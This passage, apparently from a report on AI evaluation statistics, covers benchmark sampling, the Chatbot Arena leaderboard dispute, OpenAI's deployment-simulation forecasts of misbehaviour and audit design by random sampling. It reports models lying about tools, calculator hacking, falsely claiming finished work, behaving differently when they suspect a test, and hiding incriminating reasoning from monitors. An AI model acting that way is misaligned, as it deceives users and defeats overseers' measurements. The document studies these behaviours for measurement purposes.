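which approaches 1/r as n grows. Ten thousand attempts at one problem therefore contain about as much information about the benchmark's mean as two independent attempts at randomly chosen problems. The attempts resemble each other because the problem is either easy or hard for the model. Repeating it reveals its difficulty very precisely but nothing about the difficulty of other problems. If r is 0.5, even unlimited attempts at every problem are only as good as having twice as many problems and trying each once.

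This ceiling applies to generalized accuracy, where the problems represent a larger population. More attempts at every problem keep improving the estimate of how well a model does on those exact problems. In a separate set of records, Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between attempts after accounting for each problem's difficulty. Repetition can therefore help a team a lot when it is checking whether an update changed a model's score on a fixed benchmark, but measuring performance on mathematics in general requires more problems.

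The records come from older models, and r varies between tests. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. Results on questions about simple tables varied more from question to question than results on questions about logical validity, but varied less when a model repeated the same question. Repeating the table questions would therefore improve an estimate of generalized accuracy less than repeating the logic questions would.

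### Who votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gets its prompts from the public. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models chosen by the platform, and can vote for one, call a tie or reject both. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. If one model leads another by 400 points, the odds are about ten to one that voters will prefer it.

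Visitors to Arena don't choose which models they get, so a model can't gain simply by attracting people who are easy to please. But they do choose what to ask, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data also reflect their decisions to use Arena and to vote. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes the users as a large community of model enthusiasts. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site's users tend to have an existing interest in AI. It adds that people on such sites may write short prompts to test the models instead of trying to get something done.

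An Arena score therefore estimates what these voters prefer on the prompts they write. However many votes it rests on, the score may be a poor guide for a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that votes can also change when the model has not, because a changing public judges the same fixed versions of models over many months.

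The votes are also clustered, because one person may cast many. Arena's public data do not identify voters, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), so outside analysts can't calculate the design effect. For example, if 5,000 people cast 20 votes each and r is 0.1, their 100,000 votes are equivalent to about 34,000 independent ones.

### The dispute over unequal access

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants leading up to its Llama 4 release. Companies could publish the best result and withhold the others. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

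Picking the best of many scores is another form of selection on the outcome. If a company submits 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 14 points, the highest score will be about 28 points too high on average. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard operator LMArena, accepts that this effect exists but estimates it at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would be expected to win 51.6% of votes against the lower-scored model. The response also objects that a simulation showing gains of more than 100 points used an arbitrary spread of scores.

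The size of the effect depends on how many votes each variant had when the company chose, so a small gain at 3,000 votes is compatible with a larger one at a few hundred. New votes after release gradually remove the part of the score that was due to luck. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. This is sensible, but it doesn't help if the company has chosen the variant that best suits Arena's voters. The same kind of people would still prefer that variant in new votes, whether or not other users did.

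The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of Arena's activity, not 8.8%. These figures differ mostly because of definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models whose weights are public (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena says that any company can test variants if there is capacity, and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

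Access to Arena data matters if companies train on it. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes on the live site. That is a fair objection to treating the figure as an estimate of leaderboard gains. But ArenaHard's questions resemble Arena's, so the experiment suggests that a company can improve a model on this kind of prompt by training on it, though the model may not improve as much on other kinds.

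Even without these problems, the order at the top would be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of votes, or 30 in a million, can change which model ranks first. Those votes need not be biased or fraudulent, because the leading models can be so close that a few votes decide the order.

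## Forecasting misbehaviour from random samples of traffic

A company that runs a chat service can draw prompts at random from its own traffic and see how an unreleased model would answer them, rather than rely on prompts chosen by benchmark builders or leaderboard visitors. Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation*. In a study published in June 2026, they compared its forecasts with the misbehaviour they measured after release. They also made forecasts from prompts that earlier models had failed and from a public dataset, so the study is a rare test of how much the choice of conversations matters.

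### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose ChatGPT users are talking to GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The researchers pick user messages from eligible GPT-5.2 traffic, giving every message the same chance. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued, and AI graders check them for known kinds. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast of the rate after release. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies for comparison.

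The forecast is checked against a second measurement by the same grader, which is a weaker test than checking a poll against an election result. A grader that misses half of all lies before release will probably miss about half afterwards too, so the two rates can match exactly while both are too low. The comparison tests the choice of conversations and the realism of the simulation, but not the grader.

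The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers registered three hypotheses before looking at GPT-5.4's results. They expected the simulation to forecast rates better than assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, and better than a set of difficult prompts OpenAI already used in safety testing. They also expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a very low rate. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the model's release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked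 at the outcomes.

### Prompts that earlier models had failed

The difficult prompts are real ones that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply to those about harassment 21% of the time. It did so in 0.063% of replies in ordinary traffic, a rate more than 300 times lower.

The researchers therefore had to convert these scores into rates. For each category, they plotted the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 against those models' real rates on logarithmic scales, fitted a straight line, and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no disallowed replies to the difficult prompts, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

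The simulation gave the better estimate in six of the nine categories that had difficult prompts. Almost all of its overall advantage came from three categories: non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. The p-value was 0.047, up from 0.006 before the researchers corrected a mistake in how they calculated the rival forecasts. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the result should not be described as confirmatory.

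Before a release, a team may care most about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers could compare how well the two methods predicted this in 27 cases across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

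That gap comes from only five of the 13 cases, in which the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had given a disallowed reply to the difficult prompts, so that method predicted no change and was counted wrong each time. The gap is smaller over all 27 cases, with the simulation right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the researchers analysed the other nine in retrospect. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% among its key points without mentioning that the figure leaves out smaller changes.

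The extremism misses show that prompts chosen for past failures can't reveal a change once every model passes them. In real traffic, disallowed extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 replies per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecast from the random sample was 1.3, which was too low but correctly indicated an increase.

### The rate OpenAI already knew

The simulation's other rival costs nothing. It assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study did not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66). Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show why:

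| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming work it hadn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The scoring rule penalises forecasts that gave the observed counts a low probability, so common behaviours carry the most weight. The simulation would have won if fabricated facts had been excluded, but lost again if lying about tools had been excluded as well, so the result doesn't establish that either method is better. The researchers had also first registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a much worse guide than they were. To their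 credit, they published the correction, though it weakened the case for their own method.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted better than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine others. But choosing categories with large changes means choosing those where the old rate was a bad guess, and a team can't do that before release because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

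Other summary figures have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the old rates do about as well. Calculations from the published figures give a median error of about 1.5 times for both methods, and a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. A forecast can get a high correlation just by reflecting that made-up facts are common and extremist propaganda is rare.

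Simulation can predict a change in how often a model misbehaves, which an old rate cannot. Lying about tools tripled with GPT-5.4, and the forecast was almost exactly right. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation forecast a large fall. A team relying on these forecasts would have had no way to tell before release which one was right.

### Why the forecasts missed

The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, which chance can't explain. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the real rate would have produced about 70 flagged replies, but the forecast corresponds to about three.

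To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own real traffic again. Write r(A→B) for the rate when model A answers conversations that users had with model B in the simulation, and r(A) for A's real rate after release. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast's error. In the first factor on the right, only the conversations differ, so it measures the effect of GPT-5.4's users asking different things. In the second, the model and the conversations come from the same deployment, and the main difference is between the simulated environment and the real one. The two effects can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

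The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving real users, and they say they have since addressed this.

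Random selection had no bearing on this error, because it only determines which conversations enter the sample.

Realism is harder to achieve when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage a team is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools, and tested this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. It gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

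A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them. This shows only that this judge couldn't tell the two apart. As more direct evidence, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's rates of misaligned behaviour in simulation were "just about" within error bars of those in its real coding sessions. The sample was random only among sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and those may involve simpler work than the rest.

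### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear at a rate of 0.00286% or more. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. The chance of missing at least one kind this common was therefore at most 5%, the usual limit for this kind of test. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found none.

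The weak point is the assumption that the audit notices everything that occurs ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives reason for caution, although it concerns a different monitor, one for coding agents. To imitate a behaviour nobody had thought of, OpenAI took examples that people had labelled severe and removed the description of each example's category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the examples as at least moderately serious, but fewer than half as severe. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated severe, so they might never see many cases of an unfamiliar behaviour.

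### Every sample has a date

Misbehaviour rates change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates within a single deployment with the change from one model to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median category, but the change between models was larger for the categories that varied most.

Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations would appear about three times in a typical week, and one or five cases would not be unusual. OpenAI also changed system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, during these periods. The researchers can't separate the effects of these updates from the effects of changes in what people asked.

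A random sample represents only the period it comes from. Suppose flattery on the invented service rises from 16% of conversations in the first half of a month to 24% in the second, because students arrive for exam season. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the first week would give about 16%, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. That estimate would be accurate for the week but 4 points below the monthly rate of 20%.

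The researchers drew prompts from long periods, including three months of GPT-5 traffic, to protect against seasonal changes in usage. They later concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have been better. But even the most recent traffic contains no attempts to use abilities that only the new model has.

### WildChat in place of private traffic

Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from public data, as an outside auditor would have to. They drew 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in every sampled conversation.

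Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. This is well short of the accuracy needed to decide whether to release a model, but it is surprisingly good for forecasts based on volunteers' conversations that were two or three years old.

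*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looks more closely at where WildChat fails. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user wrote only a single greeting. Across five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme cases probably inflate that figure, because a ratio becomes very large when one of the rates is near zero. But larger errors in these categories make sense, since a model has little opportunity to misreport a tool's output in a short chat.

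Outside auditors also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the original study, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, it rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which is unsurprising because a reply that hides doubt can look identical to a confident one.

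Unlike private traffic, WildChat offers a common set of prompts for models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four labs and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that both methods may simply be measuring general quality. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't remove the concern.

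### When a model recognises a test

Sampling theory assumes that observing a unit doesn't change it, as when a pollster asks about a voter's choice. But a model may behave differently if it classifies an interaction as a test. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished its work in 10% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test, but in only 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, its real rate of false claims is 9.6%. If a lab writes its own test prompts and the model recognises them all as tests, the lab will measure 2%. A simulation in which the model suspects a test 5% of the time would match the real rate of 9.6%, so the simulation only has to arouse as much suspicion as real traffic does.

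Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in several ways:

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call judges the transcript to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 | 0.84% to 76% |
| The model states that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 | 1.2% to 26.8%, alignment tests only |

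The 5.4% for real traffic came largely from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The traditional tests were easy to spot from their format. For example, they read like exam questions or asked for a file called solution.py.

These results strongly favour real prompts, but an average can hide the cases that matter. When Williams and colleagues summarised the study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader asked whether the situations that make a model suspicious are also the ones most relevant to safety. If a model could do serious harm in only one conversation in 1,000 and recognised every simulation of those conversations as fake, the overall rate of suspicion would barely change, but the forecast for serious harm would be worthless.

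Newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a large training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's September 2026 release, Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There was no real Astra traffic yet for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the 9.6% came from flaws in the simulation. The measure also counts only suspicions that a model states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the next Astra model showed still more signs of evaluation awareness.

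### How OpenAI has used the method since

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI used simulated traffic to estimate, for example, that about 0.056% of the model's replies might violate the harassment policy before other safeguards act. The card calls the method "still experimental" and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. OpenAI found these biases by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies with its replies to real users, which had different rates of misbehaviour. The card also warns that the company's process for removing personal details may cause false alarms about fabricated facts, the category that counted most against the first hypothesis.

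In its simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI reported roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as part of its evidence that Astra is better aligned. The commentary on Astra objects that flag counts on everyday tasks can't support a claim about alignment in general, and accepts only that Astra is safer in ordinary use.

As with Anthropic's offline monitors, fewer flags could mean that the monitor is missing more misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. But OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try, so the drop in flags may well mostly reflect less misbehaviour.

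*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related method with a more modest purpose. The digital bank Nubank simulates customer-service conversations before it changes its AI agents. A batch of 100 takes under ten minutes and has revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. By the rule of three, a batch with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%, which is enough to catch a broken release but not to forecast a rare behaviour. Nubank uses the simulation to guide development and does not expect it to reproduce production perfectly.

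No outside group appears to have repeated OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with later rates. Doing so requires private traffic from before and after a release, so another large lab would probably have to do it.

### The comparison still missing

The OpenAI study is good evidence that the source of the prompts matters, but it did not compare a small random sample with a huge biased log. Its random samples contained hundreds of thousands of conversations and were random only within the eligible traffic. The WildChat sample was about as large. The difficult prompts differ from the random ones in more than how they were selected, because their scores were also put through a line fitted to three points.

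A few hundred random replies would have been too few to measure these behaviours. Fabricated facts, the most common of the 20 categories, appeared in 0.32% of GPT-5.4's real replies. A random sample of 400 would contain about one case on average, and most samples of that size would contain no extremism, calculator hacking or hate.

A moderately larger random sample of a new model's real replies would estimate the rate of a behaviour about as accurately as the forecasts. If the sample contains three cases on average, its mean error is a factor of about 1.8, close to the simulation's 1.75. That takes about 1,500 replies for lying about tools, and 30,000 for a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000. A lab could therefore match the forecasts' accuracy soon after release with a much smaller sample than the study used, though users would already have encountered the behaviour by then.

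OpenAI could run the missing comparison with data it already has. It could draw many random samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 from GPT-5.4's 700,000 graded conversations and measure how far the rates in each sample fall from those in the full 700,000. It could then compare these errors with the errors from a much larger set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, using the same grader to label both sets.

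## How to design an audit by random sampling

A company can measure how often a released model misbehaves, rather than forecast it, by drawing a random sample of the model's conversations, having people grade them carefully, and calculating a rate with a valid margin of error. Survey statisticians worked out most of the methods decades ago. It is harder to get a complete list of conversations to draw from, and to find enough cases of a rare behaviour without grading millions of conversations.

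### From a claim to an estimate

An audit starts with the sentence the company wants to publish, which determines the unit and the target population. If the invented service wants to report the share of its March conversations in which the model encouraged someone to stop taking prescribed medicine, the unit is a conversation and the target population is all one billion conversations from that month.

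The company also has to decide whether to count replies that a safety filter blocked before the user saw them. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A sample taken before moderation shows what people upload, while one taken afterwards shows what users see. On a chat service, a low rate of harmful replies after filtering could come from a well-behaved model or from a good filter.

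Next, the company needs a sampling frame that contains every conversation in the population exactly once. Faults in the frame can go unnoticed for a while. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) describes a bug that put a small amount of irrelevant data into the samples Meta uses to measure rule-breaking content, though fixing it did not change the results significantly. The company can avoid gaps by sampling conversations as they take place, before any deletion rule applies. A computer can give each new conversation a random number between 0 and 1 and set the conversation aside if the number is below 0.00001, which would select about 10,000 conversations out of a billion.

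Every conversation then has an *inclusion probability*, π, which is its chance of entering the sample. These chances can differ, but the company has to know them and none can be zero. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, weights each sampled conversation by one divided by its inclusion probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here y is 1 if the conversation shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A conversation with a 1-in-2,000 chance of selection counts as 2,000 conversations when it is selected. Over many draws, it would be selected once in every 2,000, so it counts as one conversation on average. This holds for every conversation, so the estimate has no selection bias, however unequal the chances are.

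If graders can't open a sampled conversation or find it confusing, they shouldn't replace it with an easier one, because that would turn the random sample into a convenience sample. It also helps to hide from graders whether a classifier flagged a conversation, because they might be more likely to see the behaviour in one they know was flagged.

For a common behaviour, equal chances are good enough. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,500 conversations.

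### Using a classifier to decide where to look

Advice to stop taking medicine is much rarer. If it occurs in 0.1% of conversations, a simple random sample of 10,000 contains about ten cases, and the standard error is 0.032 percentage points, about a third of the rate.

Suppose the company has a classifier that takes little compute to run and flags 1% of conversations. The behaviour occurs in 8% of flagged conversations and 0.02% of the rest, or 0.0998% of all conversations. The company can treat the two groups as *strata* and draw a separate random sample from each. If it grades 5,000 conversations from each group, each flagged conversation in the sample represents 2,000 and each unflagged one represents 198,000. On average, the graders find the behaviour in 400 flagged conversations and one unflagged conversation. These represent 800,000 and 198,000 conversations, which add up to the correct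 total of 998,000.

The variance of the estimate is the sum of a part from each stratum:

$$\text{variance} = \underbrace{0.01^2\times\frac{0.08\times0.92}{5000}}_{\text{flagged: }0.15\,\times\,10^{-8}} + \underbrace{0.99^2\times\frac{0.0002\times0.9998}{5000}}_{\text{unflagged: }3.92\,\times\,10^{-8}}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, 0.020 percentage points. The unflagged conversations contain only a fifth of the cases but contribute 96% of the variance, because each case more or less found among them changes the estimate by 198,000 conversations. Grading all ten million flagged conversations would reduce the standard error only from 0.0202 to 0.0198 percentage points.

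The company would do better to grade more of the unflagged conversations. Variance is lowest when each stratum's sample is proportional to its share of the population multiplied by its standard deviation:

| How the company divides 10,000 grades | Flagged | Unflagged | Cases found, on average | Standard error, in points | Worth in random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 100 | 9,900 | 10 | 0.032 | 10,000 |
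| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 401 | 0.020 | 24,500 |
| Best split | 1,600 | 8,400 | 130 | 0.017 | 35,700 |

The equal split finds three times as many failures as the split that gives the most accurate estimate, so a team that judged its audit by the number of failures it found would choose the less accurate design.

The usual interval can also be badly wrong here. With an equal split, there is a 37% chance that the 5,000 unflagged conversations contain no cases. The estimate is then about 0.08%, and the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.088%, which misses the true rate because the formula treats the unflagged rate as known to be zero. By the rule of three, zero cases in 5,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.06% among unflagged conversations, so the upper end should be at least 0.14%.

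A bad classifier makes a stratified estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The weights depend only on how the company drew the sample, and the classifier's labels don't determine which conversations count as cases.

### Correcting a cheap grader with expert labels

A company can also run an AI grader on every conversation and have experts label a small random sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

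$$\text{estimate} = \text{grader's average over all traffic} + \text{average of (expert label} - \text{grader's label) in the sample}$$

If flattery occurs in 20% of conversations, a grader that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations will flag 22% overall. Expert labels on 1,000 random conversations would show, on average, that this rate is 2 percentage points too high, and subtracting the error gives a corrected estimate of 20%. The standard error of this estimate is 0.77 points, compared with 1.26 for an estimate from the expert labels alone. Matching that precision without the grader would take about 2,700 expert labels.

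*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this method's formula for an average is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. The precision of the estimate depends on how much the grader's errors vary.

A bad grader can make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. A tuned version, which machine learning researchers call PPI++ and survey statisticians call the generalized regression estimator, limits this danger by multiplying the grader's contribution by a number λ:

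$$\text{estimate} = \text{average expert label} + \lambda\,(\text{grader's average over all traffic} - \text{grader's average in the sample})$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. For flattery, the best λ is about 0.79, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.72 points.

Tuning matters much more for the medicine example. Suppose the company uses the classifier's flags as predictions and has experts label 10,000 random conversations. Without tuning, the standard error is 0.097 points, three times as large as with the labels alone, because false alarms outnumber real cases by about nine to one. The best λ, 0.08, reduces this to 0.031, hardly better than using no classifier. When the company used the same classifier to divide the traffic into strata, the standard error fell to 0.020 or less. So for rare behaviours, a classifier is more useful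 for choosing which conversations to grade than for correcting the result afterwards.

A complete log is valuable here because it supplies the list to draw from and lets the company calculate the grader's average for the whole population. If the company ran the grader only on the skewed log, in which 22% of conversations are flattering, the grader's average would be 23.7% instead of 22%. The final estimate would then be 1.7 percentage points too high, no matter how many random conversations the experts labelled.

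The grader doesn't have to read all one billion conversations, however. Running it on a random million would leave the standard error at 0.77 points. Survey statisticians call this a *two-phase design*, which uses a large random sample for the cheap measurement and a smaller sample within it for the expensive one. Kawano and colleagues paid about six dollars for a model to score 68,371 replies. At that price, a million would cost about $90 and a billion about $90,000, though long conversations would cost more.

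Mozer warns against using a single correction when comparing groups. Suppose a grader overstates the flattery rate by 2 points for one model and 6 points for another. If an analyst applies the average correction to both models, it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one rate from the other. The difference is still off by 4 points, and adding more labels won't reduce that error. The analyst has to correct each model's rate separately.

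### Estimates for many categories at once

A company may want a separate rate for every product or type of conversation. If it divides a few thousand labels among 60 categories, each estimate will be noisy. *Smoothing* reduces the noise by pulling each category's estimate towards the value that a statistical model predicts from the other categories. The weight on the category's own estimate is

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

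where d is the variance of that estimate and σ² measures how much the true rates vary around the model's predictions. If the two are equal, the smoothed estimate is halfway between the category's own figure and the prediction. With plenty of labels, d is small and smoothing changes little.

Kawano and colleagues tested this on two datasets for which they had every answer, labelling 10% of each. One covered a model's accuracy on 34 types of benchmark task, with about 27 labels per type. The other was PRISM, the dataset of rated replies behind their experiment on biased selection, which they divided into 63 combinations of model and conversation type, with about 108 labels each. This time the labelled sample was random. The table shows the typical error in points:

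| Method | Benchmark, using one earlier model's answers | Benchmark, using question difficulty | PRISM, using an AI judge | PRISM, using the judge and reply features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 10.6 | 7.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Tuned | 8.0 | 7.4 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Tuned and smoothed | 7.5 | 6.1 | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| Tuned and smoothed within related categories | 7.2 | 5.9 | 1.94 | 1.72 |

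The best PRISM result, 1.53, was better than the 1.68 that labels alone achieved with twice the budget. Its intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. Some of that gain may not carry over to a real service, because the reply features include whether the participant chose the reply, and few companies have such strong evidence of what users thought. The AI judge on its own reduced the error of the tuned estimates by only about 3%. Smoothing within related categories improved on that considerably.

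No smoothing method performed best in every case, so Kawano and colleagues also developed a way to choose between methods using only the labelled sample. It tests each method on a held-back part of the sample, then subtracts the noise in the held-back labels from the measured error. On PRISM, its estimate of the chosen method's error was typically within about 7% of the true error, whereas ordinary cross-validation overstated the error fourfold.

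In safety work, smoothing can hide the category that most needs attention. Suppose most categories have failure rates within about 2 points of 5%, and one new product has a true rate of 25%. With 27 labels, the unsmoothed estimate for that product would have a standard error of about 8 points. If that estimate were 25%, smoothing would pull it down to about 6%. A team looking for unusual failures should therefore check the unsmoothed estimates too, and collect more labels wherever the two differ substantially.

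### Platforms that already do this

Social media companies have measured prevalence by random sampling for years, usually by counting views instead of posts. Facebook (2019) explains that content does harm by being seen, and that a few posts get a large share of views. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity account for 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% in late 2025.

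*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, describes how YouTube uses stratified sampling. A classifier sorts views into four risk groups, with a fifth for videos that have no score yet. People review thousands of randomly drawn views a day, and YouTube adjusts each group's sample size daily, based on the previous 90 days. In early 2021, YouTube estimated that 0.18% of views broke its rules, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

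Barnett tested the design on a made-up population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. With 4,000 reviews, the five groups gave a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample. Using nine groups reduced it only to 0.052. Barnett judged the method sound, but had no access to YouTube's data or code and did not evaluate the classifier or the reviewers. The conclusion of Barnett's review gives the rate as about 0.01%, apparently confusing it with the margin of error.

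The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues described in February 2026 gives each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into a few groups. An item's chance rises with its weight, which is the number of views it received that day multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking content some chance of selection. In one pass through the data, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, divides −log U by the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results.

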